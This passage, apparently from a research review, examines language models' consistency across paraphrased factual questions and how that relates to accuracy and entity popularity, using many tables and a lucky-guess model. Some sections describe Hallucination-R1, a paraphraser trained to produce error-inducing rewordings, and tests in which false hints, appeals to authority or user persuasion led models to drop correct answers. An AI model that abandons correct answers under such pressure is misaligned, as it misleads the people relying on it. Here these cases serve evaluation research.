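PopQA-TP, a dataset that Rabinovich and colleagues released in 2023, meets several of these conditions. It takes the 14,267 questions of PopQA, which come with page views for each entity, and adds 3 to 10 paraphrases of each, for a total of 118,643 questions. The researchers wrote the paraphrases by hand because automatic tools sometimes changed the meaning, for example by asking for a song's vocalist instead of its composer. All questions of one type use the same set of wordings, whether the entity is rare or famous.

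Five models from 2022 and 2023 generated answers to the questions without random sampling. Their accuracy was low by current standards, from about 9% for MT0-XXL to 22.4% for MPT-Instruct2. Consistency here is the average similarity in meaning between answers about the same fact.

Across the 16 question types, consistency rose with accuracy, except on religion, where all five models were consistent but often wrong. However, these averages compare question types, not entities.

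### Predicting which answers are right

To compare entities within each type, Rabinovich and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a correct answer to the original question depended on four factors at once: the type of question, the logarithm of the entity's page views, the consistency of the answers across wordings, and "certainty", the similarity between ten answers sampled from the original wording at a temperature of 0.5. The effect of each factor could differ between types of question.

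They then removed factors to see how much worse the predictions became. The table gives the results for Flan-UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters. A fit of 0 means the factors explain nothing, and the last column covers only the question types that the model answered with more than 10% accuracy.

| Factors used | Fit, all questions | Correct predictions, all questions | Correct predictions, easier types |
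|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.479 | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| All except popularity | 0.442 | 91.1% | 80.3% |
| All except type of question | 0.362 | 90.4% | 78.2% |
| Consistency and certainty | 0.352 | 90.2% | 78.1% |
| Certainty only | 0.328 | 89.2% | 76.9% |
| Consistency only | 0.264 | 88.6% | 75.3% |
| None (always predict a wrong answer) | – | 87.4% | 69.6% |

Consistency alone improves the predictions, though only slightly on the full set, where predicting "wrong" is nearly always correct. Adding popularity to consistency and certainty raises the fit only from 0.352 to 0.362. Popularity helps more when the regression also includes question type, probably because page views for a country and a film are hard to compare.

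For two types of question, the paper reports how much each factor matters with the others held fixed. It calls the figures coefficients, but their confidence intervals show that they are odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. For capitals, a one-standard-deviation increase in consistency multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.68, compared with 2.29 for certainty and 1.64 for popularity. For sports, the figures were 1.82 for consistency and 1.47 for certainty, while popularity had no detectable effect (0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.15). So among entities with similar page views, the model was more likely to be right about those it answered consistently.

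The strength of this relationship varied by model and question type. According to the paper's appendix, consistency contributes relatively little on its own, and the test of its effect was not significant for three of the five models. But that test covers only questions about authors, which the regression uses as its reference type. The effect of consistency differed significantly between question types in four of the five models. On questions about countries, GPT-NeoX was slightly less likely to be right when its answers were more consistent, with the other factors held equal.

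The regression doesn't show that consistency helps predict accuracy beyond what exposure explains, because consistency may reflect differences in exposure that page views miss, especially among obscure entities. Some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy is also built in. Correct answers to the same question match each other, and the consistency score includes the answer to the original question, whose accuracy the regression predicts. The regression also doesn't show whether answers about famous entities are more consistent than answers about rare ones.

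### A result that points the other way

Bajpai and colleagues compared answers by popularity and found more variation for famous entities. They gave Llama-2 models, released by Meta in 2023, ten wordings of PopQA questions, each preceded by 16 example questions of the same type with answers. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one, then calculated the standard deviation of the scores across the ten wordings. On questions about screenwriters, the type shown in the paper, this variation grew with popularity in all four models plotted. They measured popularity as the average of the page views for the film and its screenwriter.

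The floor effect described earlier could produce this pattern. The paper doesn't report accuracy by popularity, so we can't check this from its figures, but results from other studies suggest that the effect would be large. *Analyzing and Improving Coherence of Large Language Models in Question Answering* (Lauriola, Campese and Moschitti, 2025) tested Llama-2 70B on 5,518 facts from PopQA-TP, which is exactly the number of questions in the dataset about directors, producers and screenwriters. The model gave no correct answer under any of five wordings for 4,210 of these facts (76%). The models in Bajpai and colleagues' plot have only 7 or 13 billion parameters, and probably fail completely on many of the rarer films.

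*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests how large the effect could be. Llama-3 8B, a somewhat later model, gave correct answers for about 5% of the least popular entities and 52% of the most popular. If all facts within a group were equally hard, the standard deviation would be 0.22 for the first group and 0.50 for the second, so variation would more than double even though the model was no more sensitive to wording. Facts do differ in difficulty, so the real figures would be lower in both groups, but low accuracy on rare films would still lead us to expect a rise like the one in the plot.

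The wordings may contribute too. One asks who was "the primary influencer" in shaping the screenplay, which might refer to a director or the author of the original novel. A model that knows a famous film well could name one of these people and lose a point, whereas its answer for an obscure film would probably be wrong anyway.

The floor effect doesn't explain the paper's other main finding, which compares activity inside the models and doesn't depend on whether their answers are right. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing a feed-forward network. Earlier research suggests that these networks store much of the model's factual knowledge. Bajpai and colleagues recorded the networks' activity for the ten wordings of each question and compared batches of 50 questions. In the middle layers, activity was less similar across wordings for the most popular questions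 than for the least popular.

But less similar activity doesn't necessarily mean less consistent answers. As popularity rose, the models also assigned a higher probability to the correct answer in their final layers, which fits poorly with the abstract's claim that answers become less accurate. A model may process the wordings of a question about a famous entity differently and still reach the same answer. Conversely, a name that hardly occurs in the training text may activate little specific information under any wording, which would make the activity look similar. Some of the difference in activity may also come from differences in meaning between the wordings. One wording for capitals is "What is the primary city in ...?", and for Australia a well-informed answer could be Sydney.

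### Newer results by popularity

Two later studies found more stable results for popular entities, but neither measured consistency across paraphrases. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, had GPT-4.1-mini list facts about a topic, then asked it about each new entity it named until no new ones appeared. They did this ten times for each of three topics, with identical prompts and a temperature of zero, and checked which entities reappeared in other runs.

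For ancient Babylon, the overlap in names was 0.22 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for entities missing from Wikidata and 0.51 for the quarter with the most Wikidata statements. When names with nearly the same meaning also counted as matches, the share with a match rose from 48.7% in the first group to 72.3% in the second. For companies in a German stock index, this share rose from 50% to 81% in the second most popular quarter, then dipped to 78% in the most popular.

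This is evidence that a model's output about rare entities is less repeatable even when the question stays the same. However, it concerns which entities the model mentions, not whether the model gives the same answer about them. Obscure things also often lack a standard name, and some of the entities missing from Wikidata may not exist.

*Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) examined whether a model's answer fits with its answers to related questions. The topics had a median popularity of about 7 on a 10-point scale where the fit was good and about 4 where it was poor. Some answers came up in more than 80% of repeated attempts but still fitted poorly with the model's answers to related questions. The paper attributes these cases to memorised facts about obscure topics. The popularity ratings came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which also rated the poorly fitting cases as more difficult,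 so the comparison doesn't separate rarity from difficulty.

A better test would use a model that is about equally accurate on rare and famous entities, so that average accuracy could not explain any difference in consistency. Llama 4 Scout, a 2025 Meta model, may be such a model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) found that it recovered only 6–8% of the reference facts at every level of popularity, and that 51–54% of its statements were correct at each level. Researchers could reword questions about the facts it does produce and compare its consistency on rare and famous entities.

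### Are more accurate models more consistent?

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why some models are more consistent than others. Of the five models in PopQA-TP, the two most accurate, MPT-Instruct2 and GPT-NeoX, were less consistent than the other three. Lauriola and colleagues found a similar mismatch among four models from 2023 and 2024. They measured accuracy by exact matching and consistency by how similar in meaning the answers to five wordings of a question were. They then repeated the test with five more wordings of the same question included in the prompt.

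| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with extra wordings | Answer similarity | Similarity with extra wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 16.7% | 20.3% | 53.2% | 81.2% |
| Llama-2 70B | 15.7% | 17.4% | 81.4% | 84.5% |
| Smaug-72B | 13.9% | 18.4% | 54.5% | 76.0% |
| Phi-3 mini | 5.0% | 5.1% | 43.5% | 61.7% |

Without the extra wordings, Llama-2 was slightly less accurate than Mixtral, but its answers were far more similar. Most of that similarity must come from wrong answers. Even if Llama-2's answers had been identical for every fact it got right at least once, the answers for the other 76% of facts would need an average similarity of at least 0.75 to produce the overall score. Some of these wrong answers may be default answers. Others may be full sentences that repeat the film's title, which would make answers more similar even when they give different names.

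Accuracy also doesn't explain the difference in consistency between two models in *Same Question, Different Answers*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen-3 4B was 36% accurate and Qwen-3 32B was 65% accurate. Because these figures are almost equally far from 50%, the simple formula predicts that the models would switch between right and wrong about equally often. But 47% of the smaller model's questions received more than one label, compared with 26% for the larger model. Part of the gap may come from switching between wrong answers and refusals.

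The relationship is still uneven among more recent models. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors, then used it to reword PopQA questions that eight models had answered correctly. GPT-5, which was 69% accurate on the original questions, lost 8% of its correct answers after one rewording. DeepSeek-V3 was 33% accurate and lost 46%, while the much smaller Llama-3.1 8B was 22% accurate and lost 37%. The most accurate model was by far the most stable, but among the weaker ones higher accuracy didn't guarantee greater stability.

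### Raising consistency on purpose

When different models are compared, some other difference between them could affect both consistency and accuracy. A more direct approach is to make one model more consistent and see whether its accuracy also changes.

Lauriola and colleagues' extra wordings do this without any training. Phi-3 mini's answers became much more similar, but its accuracy hardly moved. The results for Mixtral show what can happen to individual facts:

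| Wordings answered correctly, out of five | Facts, original prompt | Facts, with extra wordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,029 | 4,196 |
| One to four | 868 | 263 |
| All five | 621 | 1,059 |

Strict accuracy rose from 11% to 19%, while any-wording accuracy fell from 27% to 24%. Both changes made Mixtral more consistent, since it got more facts right under every wording but also more facts wrong under every wording. Some of the gain in consistency would occur with any method of this kind, because every prompt about a fact included the same five extra wordings, which made the prompts more alike.

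*Same Question, Different Answers* tried a related method, in which the model writes its own paraphrases before answering. The share of correct answers on SimpleQA rose for six of seven models, which the paper interprets as better recall of knowledge the models already had. For some models, though, the main change was that they declined less often. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9% to 12%, but its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. GPT-4.1's results support the paper's interpretation better, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% with almost no increase in wrong ones.

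In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) trained models to answer consistently across paraphrases by teaching them to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that the same option was still correct. The test uses multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and mathematics, each in its original wording and two paraphrases, with the options in eight different orders. Choi calculated the accuracy for each wording over the eight orders, then the standard deviation of the three accuracies. The published score is the negative base-2 logarithm of the average standard deviation. The table converts this score back to a spread in percentage points, where lower means more consistent.

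| Model and questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Spread before | Spread after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, general knowledge | 78.1% | 79.8% | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% | 68.5% | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% | 73.5% | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% | 40.5% | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% | 82.1% | 13.9 | 13.2 |
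| Qwen-3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% | 95.1% | 4.5 | 3.5 |

In four of the six cases, consistency and accuracy improved together. The exceptions were both on mathematics, where Llama became more consistent but less accurate and Mistral did the opposite. Mistral's accuracy moved closer to 50%, where variation tends to be greatest, which can explain its drop in consistency. Llama's accuracy also moved towards 50%, but its spread fell by almost a quarter, so the same effect can't explain its result.

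The Llama result has a different weakness. Choi kept only questions on which this same model had answered every option order correctly for one or two of the three wordings. This selected the model's least stable questions, so almost any change to the model could make it look more stable on them. The trained models also received a different prompt from the untrained ones, which may explain part of the effect. The questions are also multiple-choice, and many require calculation rather than recall of facts about rare entities.

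*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) avoids the first of these problems. It trained a model that answers questions about chest X-rays, rewarding both correct answers and stable ones. On 158 yes-or-no questions, the share of answers that changed under a paraphrase fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate gain or loss in accuracy, but consistency clearly improved without a matching rise in accuracy.

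Other training methods improved both consistency and accuracy. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) reports that people judged more of Llama-2 7B's answers correct after it was trained for consistency. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because its training could reward agreement alone, without using any correct answers. Its system looks up documents before answering. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the share of answers that exactly matched a listed correct answer rose from 42.0% to 51.5%.

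The paper suggests that the training pushes the model to respond to what the paraphrases have in common. Since the grading required an exact match, some of the gain may also come from more uniform formatting. The documents probably matter too, because when they contain the correct answer, the model's answers to different paraphrases are likely to converge on it. Without documents, a model that knows nothing about an entity could get the same reward by giving the same wrong answer to every paraphrase.

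## Once a model has answered correctly, how often does rewording break the answer?

Training can make a model more consistent by stabilising its right answers or by making its wrong answers more uniform, and either change raises an overall consistency score. To separate the two effects, researchers take only the questions a model has answered correctly and check whether it still answers correctly when they are reworded.

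### Known and unknown facts in ParaRel

In 2021, Elazar and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with ParaRel, their fill-in-the-blank test, which covers 38 types of fact with an average of nearly nine wordings each. They measured consistency on the 31 types that allow only one correct answer. They counted a fact as known if the model answered correctly under at least one wording, then calculated answer consistency separately for known and unknown facts. The last column below is strict accuracy divided by any-wording accuracy, which is roughly the share of known facts that the model got right under every wording.

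| Model | Consistency, known facts | Consistency, unknown facts | Known facts right under every wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 63.8% | 46.5% | 43% |
| BERT-large | 65.2% | 48.1% | 45% |
| RoBERTa-base | 56.3% | 43.9% | 29% |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.5% | 46.8% | 37% |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 57.5% | 40.5% | 40% |

All seven models in the study were more consistent on known facts than on unknown ones, by 12 to 17 percentage points. Every answer on an unknown fact is wrong by definition, but 40–50% of pairs of answers still matched, partly because the test offered a limited set of options.

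Counting a fact as known after one correct answer is a lenient standard. BERT-large correctly answered "Nissan" when the sentence said that the Nissan Livina Geniss "is produced by" a company, but "Renault" when the verb was "created". This fact counts as known, although the model could have taken its one correct answer from the car's name. BERT-large answered correctly under every wording for fewer than half of the facts it knew by this standard.

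Two matching correct answers don't prove that the model drew both from a single stored fact. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which compares answers across languages, points out that a model may have learned a correct answer separately in each language. The same could happen with two common wordings in one language.

Correct answers were more stable in models trained on more text. Elazar and colleagues tested four versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million to 1 billion tokens. For the three smallest training sets, 17–25% of the facts answered correctly under the standard wording were also answered correctly under every other wording. For the largest set, the share was 47%. The extra text gave the model more exposure to both the facts and the phrases used in the test, so the result doesn't show which of the two made the answers more stable.

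Training for consistency also helped. The researchers trained BERT-base on three types of fact to give similar probabilities to the possible answers under every wording, then tested it on 25 other types. Accuracy rose only from 45.6% to 47.4%, but strict accuracy rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The share of correct answers that stayed correct under every wording therefore increased from 60% to 70%. Without the ordinary fill-in-the-blank training that accompanied this method, consistency rose to 80.8% but accuracy fell to 16.9%.

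### Correct once and correct every time

Hagström and colleagues repeated the test in 2023 with larger models. Their revised version, ParaRel*, covers 30 types of fact. The table compares accuracy under the standard wording with strict accuracy. The Atlas model looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Strict accuracy ÷ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 39% | 22% | 0.56 |
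| BERT-large | 48% | 29% | 0.60 |
| LLaMA-7B | 67% | 36% | 0.54 |
| LLaMA-65B | 75% | 43% | 0.57 |
| Atlas-base | 80% | 42% | 0.53 |
| Atlas-large | 81% | 47% | 0.58 |

Accuracy doubles from the top of the table to the bottom, but the ratio stays between 0.53 and 0.60 for all ten models and settings in the study. Taken at face value, this means that more than 40% of correct answers fail under some other wording, and that this share is no lower for more accurate models.

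These figures are averages over types of fact, and results vary greatly between types. LLaMA-65B's strict accuracy has a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across types. Its ratio of 0.57 would also result if rewording never broke its correct answers for 57% of the types, and each of the other types had one bad template on which the model always failed. Several types do have awkward templates, so the ratio may be steady across models partly because they were all tested on the same flawed templates.

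Strict accuracy is also a poor measure of how often a single rewording breaks a correct answer. Suppose a fact has nine wordings and 43% of correct answers fail under at least one of the other eight. A randomly chosen rewording then breaks about 5% of correct answers if each of those that fail does so under only one wording, and 43% if each fails under all eight.

### Losses and gains that cancel out

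*Same Question, Different Answers* uses a measure that is less sensitive to one bad wording. It compares the verdict on the original question with the most common verdict across wordings, so a correct answer counts as lost only if "correct" is no longer the most common verdict. The study gave 13 models random samples of 1,129 SimpleQA questions and 511 TruthfulQA questions, and also maths problems. The models answered at temperature zero. Four language models graded each answer, and the researchers accepted a verdict only if at least three agreed, including both OpenAI judges.

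In the table, "other answers" means wrong answers and refusals. The last two columns show how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost and gained, calculated by multiplying each rate by the share of questions it applies to.

| Model and questions | Original accuracy | Correct answers lost | Other answers corrected | Points lost | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 4.4 |
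| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 31.9% | 3.6% | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, SimpleQA | 15.7% | 16.6% | 2.4% | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, SimpleQA | 9.1% | 41.5% | 1.6% | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen-3 32B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 32.6% | 0.7% | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 13.5% | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen-3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 10.7% | 11.9% | 7.0 | 4.1 |
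| Llama-3 8B, TruthfulQA | 28.8% | 21.1% | 8.5% | 6.1 | 6.1 |

When the SimpleQA questions were reworded, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of its correct answers but correctly answered 7.2% of the questions it had originally missed. Because it had originally missed far more questions than it got right, it gained about as many correct answers as it lost, and its accuracy changed by only 0.1 points. Llama-3 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA didn't change, even though about 12% of its answers switched between correct and incorrect.

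A model can get some wordings of a question wrong and still answer most of them correctly. Under the stricter rule that every wording must be answered correctly, GPT-4.1 kept 65% of its correct SimpleQA answers, GPT-4o kept 38% and GPT-3.5 kept 23%. The study also found that GPT-4.1 correctly answered at least one paraphrase of 20% of the SimpleQA questions and 45% of the TruthfulQA questions that it had originally missed.

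Loss rates were generally higher where accuracy was lower. Every model in the table with results on both tests lost a larger share of its correct answers on SimpleQA, where it got fewer questions right. GPT-4.1 was 94% accurate on a set of school maths problems and lost only 1.9% of its correct answers there. We would expect this pattern if correct answers on hard questions are more often lucky or borderline, so a high loss rate need not mean that the model has stored the facts but fails to recall them.

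Some rates also come from very few answers. Qwen-3 1.7B lost 73% of its correct SimpleQA answers, but it had only 11 correct answers to begin with. Small counts also make it hard to tell whether step-by-step reasoning protects correct answers on SimpleQA. When Qwen-3 8B reasoned before answering, its loss rate fell from 61% to 37%, while the rate for Qwen-3 32B rose from 33% to 41%. Each of these four rates is based on 19 to 43 correct answers. The TruthfulQA results are clearer because the models answered more questions correctly. Reasoning reduced the loss rate for five of the six Qwen-3 models, for example from 10.7% to 4.4% for the 32B version.

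### Does the original wording have an advantage?

Models may have seen benchmark questions during training. If they had memorised answers to the exact wording, paraphrases would break correct answers but rarely repair wrong ones. *Same Question, Different Answers* argues that changes in both directions suggest memorised questions can't be the whole explanation.

Still, rewording sometimes breaks more answers than it fixes. On the school maths problems, all 13 models had lower average accuracy on paraphrases than on the original wording, by 3 to 6 percentage points. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, found a similar drop on multiple-choice science questions, using one paraphrase of each. Mistral-7B's accuracy on the easier set fell from 84% to 74%, so the rewording must have broken at least 12% of its correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B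 fell from 90% to 84%, a loss of at least 7% of its correct answers. The true losses were higher, since some wrong answers became right. But the automatic checks looked only for empty, unchanged or very short paraphrases, and some that passed had added or left out information.

Rewording can also raise accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) examined how a small model's answers to science questions changed when the test allowed for different phrasings of the answer options. In English, 149 answers went from right to wrong and 102 from wrong to right, a net loss of 1.9 percentage points. In Spanish, accuracy rose. The paper attributes the difference to how well the original phrasing matched the text the model had learned from. A benchmark's standard wording may therefore be unusually easy or hard for a model, and the number of broken answers depends partly on the starting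 wording.

### Refusals count as broken answers

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini had similar accuracy on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o lost almost twice as large a share of its correct answers when questions were reworded. A likely reason is that it refuses far more often. It declined to answer 56% of the original questions, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Refusal was GPT-4o's most common response across wordings for 66% of the questions, so rewording made it more cautious overall. Some of its lost answers probably became refusals, which are less harmful than wrong answers.

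Refusals have an even larger effect on the share of questions with mixed verdicts, which the study uses as its broadest measure of instability. When mixed verdicts include a correct answer, the model was right under some wordings but not all, so the share of such questions can't exceed any-wording accuracy minus strict accuracy. In the remaining mixed cases, the model switched between wrong answers and refusals. The table applies this calculation to SimpleQA.

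| Model | Original accuracy | Questions with mixed verdicts | Mixtures with a correct answer (at most) | Wrong answers and refusals only (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 29.7% | 24.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 33.8% | 23.4% | 10.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.1% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 4.2% | 35.5% | 7.1% | 28.4% |
| Llama-3 8B | 3.5% | 32.9% | 5.9% | 27.0% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 1.1% | 47.2% | 2.1% | 45.1% |

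At most 2.1 of the 47.2 percentage points of mixed verdicts for Qwen-3 1.7B involve a correct answer, so the model mostly alternated between wrong answers and refusals. For GPT-4.1, up to four-fifths of the mixed verdicts may involve a correct answer.

The overall rates in the table are uncertain. The paper's appendix reports mixed verdicts separately for questions a model originally got right and questions it missed, and combining those figures gives rates well above the table's, 39% for GPT-4.1 and 61% for Qwen-3 1.7B. The conclusion about Qwen-3 1.7B holds with either figure, because its any-wording accuracy on the paraphrases was only 2.4%.

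*PROOF* (2026) found the same problem in a multiple-choice test. Among questions that models had answered correctly, the most damaging wording broke between 9% and 79% of answers, depending on the model. Many of the broken answers became refusals or claims that no option was correct. The wordings included false hints and appeals to authority, so the rates don't measure the effect of paraphrasing alone. Neutral changes also had large effects. An instruction to be concise lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B by 27 percentage points and raised that of IBM's Granite 3.3 8B by 15.

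### Paraphrases designed to cause errors

Most of the rates so far come from paraphrases that researchers did not choose for their difficulty. Yu and colleagues built a paraphrasing model, Hallucination-R1, whose results show how many correct answers fail when the rewording is deliberately challenging. They started with about 7,000 questions that Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, had answered correctly. The first stage of training rewarded the paraphraser for preserving a question's meaning and varying its wording. The second stage also rewarded it when its paraphrase led Qwen2.5-3B to answer wrongly. A paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model decided that it had changed the question.

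The researchers then tested other models and measured how many of their correct answers failed after one rewording, and how many failed for at least one of five rewordings. The table shows results for PopQA and SimpleQuestions, another set of questions that each ask for one fact from a database.

| Model | PopQA, one rewording | PopQA, any of five | SimpleQuestions, one rewording | SimpleQuestions, any of five |
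|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 17.6% | 9.9% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 36.5% | 80.9% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 38.1% | 81.9% | 34.6% | 71.2% |

One rewording broke more of DeepSeek-V3's correct answers than of Llama-3.1 8B's, but five rewordings together broke more of Llama's. DeepSeek-V3 tended to fail repeatedly on the same facts, while Llama's failures were spread over more of them. If each rewording had an independent 39.8% chance of breaking an answer, five would have broken 92% of DeepSeek-V3's correct answers on SimpleQuestions, but they broke only 51%. We therefore can't tell from a single failure rate whether a model has a group of fragile answers or is moderately unreliable on almost everything. The order reversed both on PopQA, which used exact matching, and on SimpleQuestions, where a language model graded the answers,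 so exact matching doesn't explain the pattern.

The failure rates are high partly because the paraphraser was instructed to find wording that would expose weaknesses, with double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language as suggestions. Given the same instruction but no special training for the task, DeepSeek-V3 broke 51% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct answers on TruthfulQA with one rewording each, compared with 46% for Hallucination-R1. Training made Hallucination-R1, a small model, good at this task, but a larger model could break as many answers just by following the instruction.

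Ordinary paraphrases broke far fewer TruthfulQA answers than Hallucination-R1's paraphrases did. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Qwen-2.5 7B kept 57% of its correct answers under every wording, and Llama-3.1 8B kept 50%. Under five paraphrases from Hallucination-R1, they kept 14% and 13%. The two studies used different judges and samples, but the models' original accuracy was similar in both, so the difference probably comes mainly from the paraphrases. Hallucination-R1's results are therefore closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary user would see.

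Yu and colleagues also tested whether training on difficult paraphrases makes correct answers more stable. They trained Qwen3-8B on reworded SimpleQuestions items with their correct answers, then tested it on up to eight DeepSeek-V3 paraphrases of each PopQA question. Strict accuracy rose from 6.1% to 10.6%, while any-wording accuracy fell from 26.5% to 24.5%. Most of the gain in strict accuracy must therefore have come from questions the model could already answer under some wordings.

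## Are correct answers about rare entities more fragile than correct answers about famous ones?

When questions are reworded, models tend to lose a larger share of their correct answers on questions that are hard for them, so they probably lose a larger share on rare entities too. But lucky guesses might explain the whole difference, because they make up more of a model's correct answers when it knows less.

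### How lucky hits imitate fragility

Let *p* again be the share of wordings under which a model answers a question about a given fact correctly. Across a group of facts, the share answered correctly under one wording is the mean of *p*. If wordings are independent draws, the share answered correctly under two is the mean of *p*². Conditional consistency is therefore

mean of *p*² ÷ mean of *p*.

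Conditional consistency also equals *A* + *V*/*A*, where *A* is average accuracy and *V* is the variance of *p* across facts. It can't fall below accuracy, so it can fall much lower for rare entities than for famous ones.

Suppose a model answers correctly under 95% of wordings when it knows a fact and under 5% when it guesses. These rates are the same for famous and rare entities, but the model knows 80% of the famous facts and only 10% of the rare ones. For the famous facts, the mean of *p* is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, the mean of *p*² is 0.7225, and conditional consistency is 0.94. For the rare facts, the two means are 0.14 and 0.0925, and conditional consistency is 0.66.

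Rewording the question makes 6% of the correct answers about famous entities wrong, compared with 34% of those about rare ones, although the model's knowledge is equally robust in both groups. The difference comes from lucky guesses, which make up 1% of the correct answers about famous entities and 32% of those about rare ones.

Now suppose that the rare facts are brittle. The model has stored 20% of them but produces each under only 60% of wordings, and it guesses the rest correctly 2.5% of the time. Accuracy is again 0.14, and conditional consistency is 0.52. That is lower than 0.66, but a model would have the same accuracy and conditional consistency if it knew 7.4% of the rare facts robustly and guessed the others correctly 7.5% of the time. So we can't tell from these two measures whether a model has brittle knowledge or is just guessing.

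### Testing a third wording

A better test selects facts for which the model has answered two wordings correctly, then checks a third wording. The chance that the third answer is correct equals the mean of *p*³ divided by the mean of *p*². The table applies this formula to the invented groups.

| Group | Share of facts and their *p* | Accuracy | Lucky hits among correct answers | Conditional consistency | Third wording correct after two |
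|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 80% at 0.95, 20% at 0.05 | 0.77 | 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Rare, equally robust | 10% at 0.95, 90% at 0.05 | 0.14 | 32% | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Rare, equally robust, luckier guesses | 7.4% at 0.95, 92.6% at 0.075 | 0.14 | 50% | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Rare, brittle | 20% at 0.6, 80% at 0.025 | 0.14 | 14% | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The test works because a guess is rarely right twice. A guess with a 5% chance of being right is right on both wordings once in 400 tries, while a robustly known fact is answered correctly on both 90% of the time. In the second row, lucky hits fall from 32% of the selected facts to about 2%. A brittle fact with a *p* of 0.6 is still answered correctly on both wordings 36% of the time, and in those cases the answer to the third wording is wrong 40% of the time.

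*Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) uses the same reasoning to screen out guessing. A model that picks at random among five options has about a one in ten million chance of being right ten times out of ten.

Two correct answers are not enough to rule out guessing when guessing is easy. If the model in the second row had a 25% chance of guessing correctly, as on a four-option question, it would get the third wording right 68% of the time for rare facts and 94% for famous ones, which would wrongly suggest that correct answers about rare facts are more fragile. Requiring five correct answers before testing a sixth would nearly remove the difference (94% and 95%).

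However, stricter selection also removes the most brittle facts. Suppose that half of the brittle facts in the last row had a *p* of 0.9 and the other half a *p* of 0.3. Their average would still be 0.6, but the model would get the third wording right 84% of the time, because few of the weaker facts would pass the first two. A lower score for rare entities on hard-to-guess questions is therefore fairly good evidence of fragility, while equal scores are weaker evidence against it.

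The test does not work when a model makes stable guesses, such as inferring the right answer from an entity's name. Adding such guesses for 5% of the facts in the last row, each correct under 95% of wordings, would raise the score from 0.60 to 0.73. Requiring more correct answers would make the problem worse, so researchers have to leave out questions whose answers are easy to guess.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, used a two-wording requirement to choose facts for a study of how models respond to false corrections. Only 1.5–20.9% of their 1,500 questions qualified, depending on the model. They tried a third wording only after a user had persuaded the model to accept a wrong answer, so the results don't show how often rewording alone breaks a correct answer. In one comparison of 47 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B recovered the correct answer in 24 cases with the original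 wording and 29 with the new one. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the new wording was harder.

A test that compares rare and famous entities would need many questions, because so few rare facts qualify. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 90% on the third wording, researchers would need about 430 qualifying facts in each group. If the model knew a tenth of the rare facts, researchers would have to start with roughly 5,000 rare facts. PopQA-TP is large enough for a test of about this size, although some of its question types are easy to guess.

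Existing data allow a rough estimate, not split by popularity, of how often a model that answers one wording of a question correctly also answers another correctly. In the test by Lauriola and colleagues, Mixtral answered all five wordings correctly for 621 facts about films and between one and four for 868. Whatever the exact counts for those 868, when Mixtral answered one wording correctly, it must have answered another correctly between 73% and 87% of the time. When it answered two correctly, it must have answered a third correctly at least 80% of the time.

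### How common are lucky hits?

The size of the selection effect depends on how often guesses succeed. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* found that Llama-3 8B had an accuracy of 5% on the least popular entities and 52% on the most popular. If the model's guesses succeeded 2% of the time and it answered known facts correctly 95% of the time, lucky guesses would make up 39% of its correct answers about the least popular entities and 2% about the most popular.

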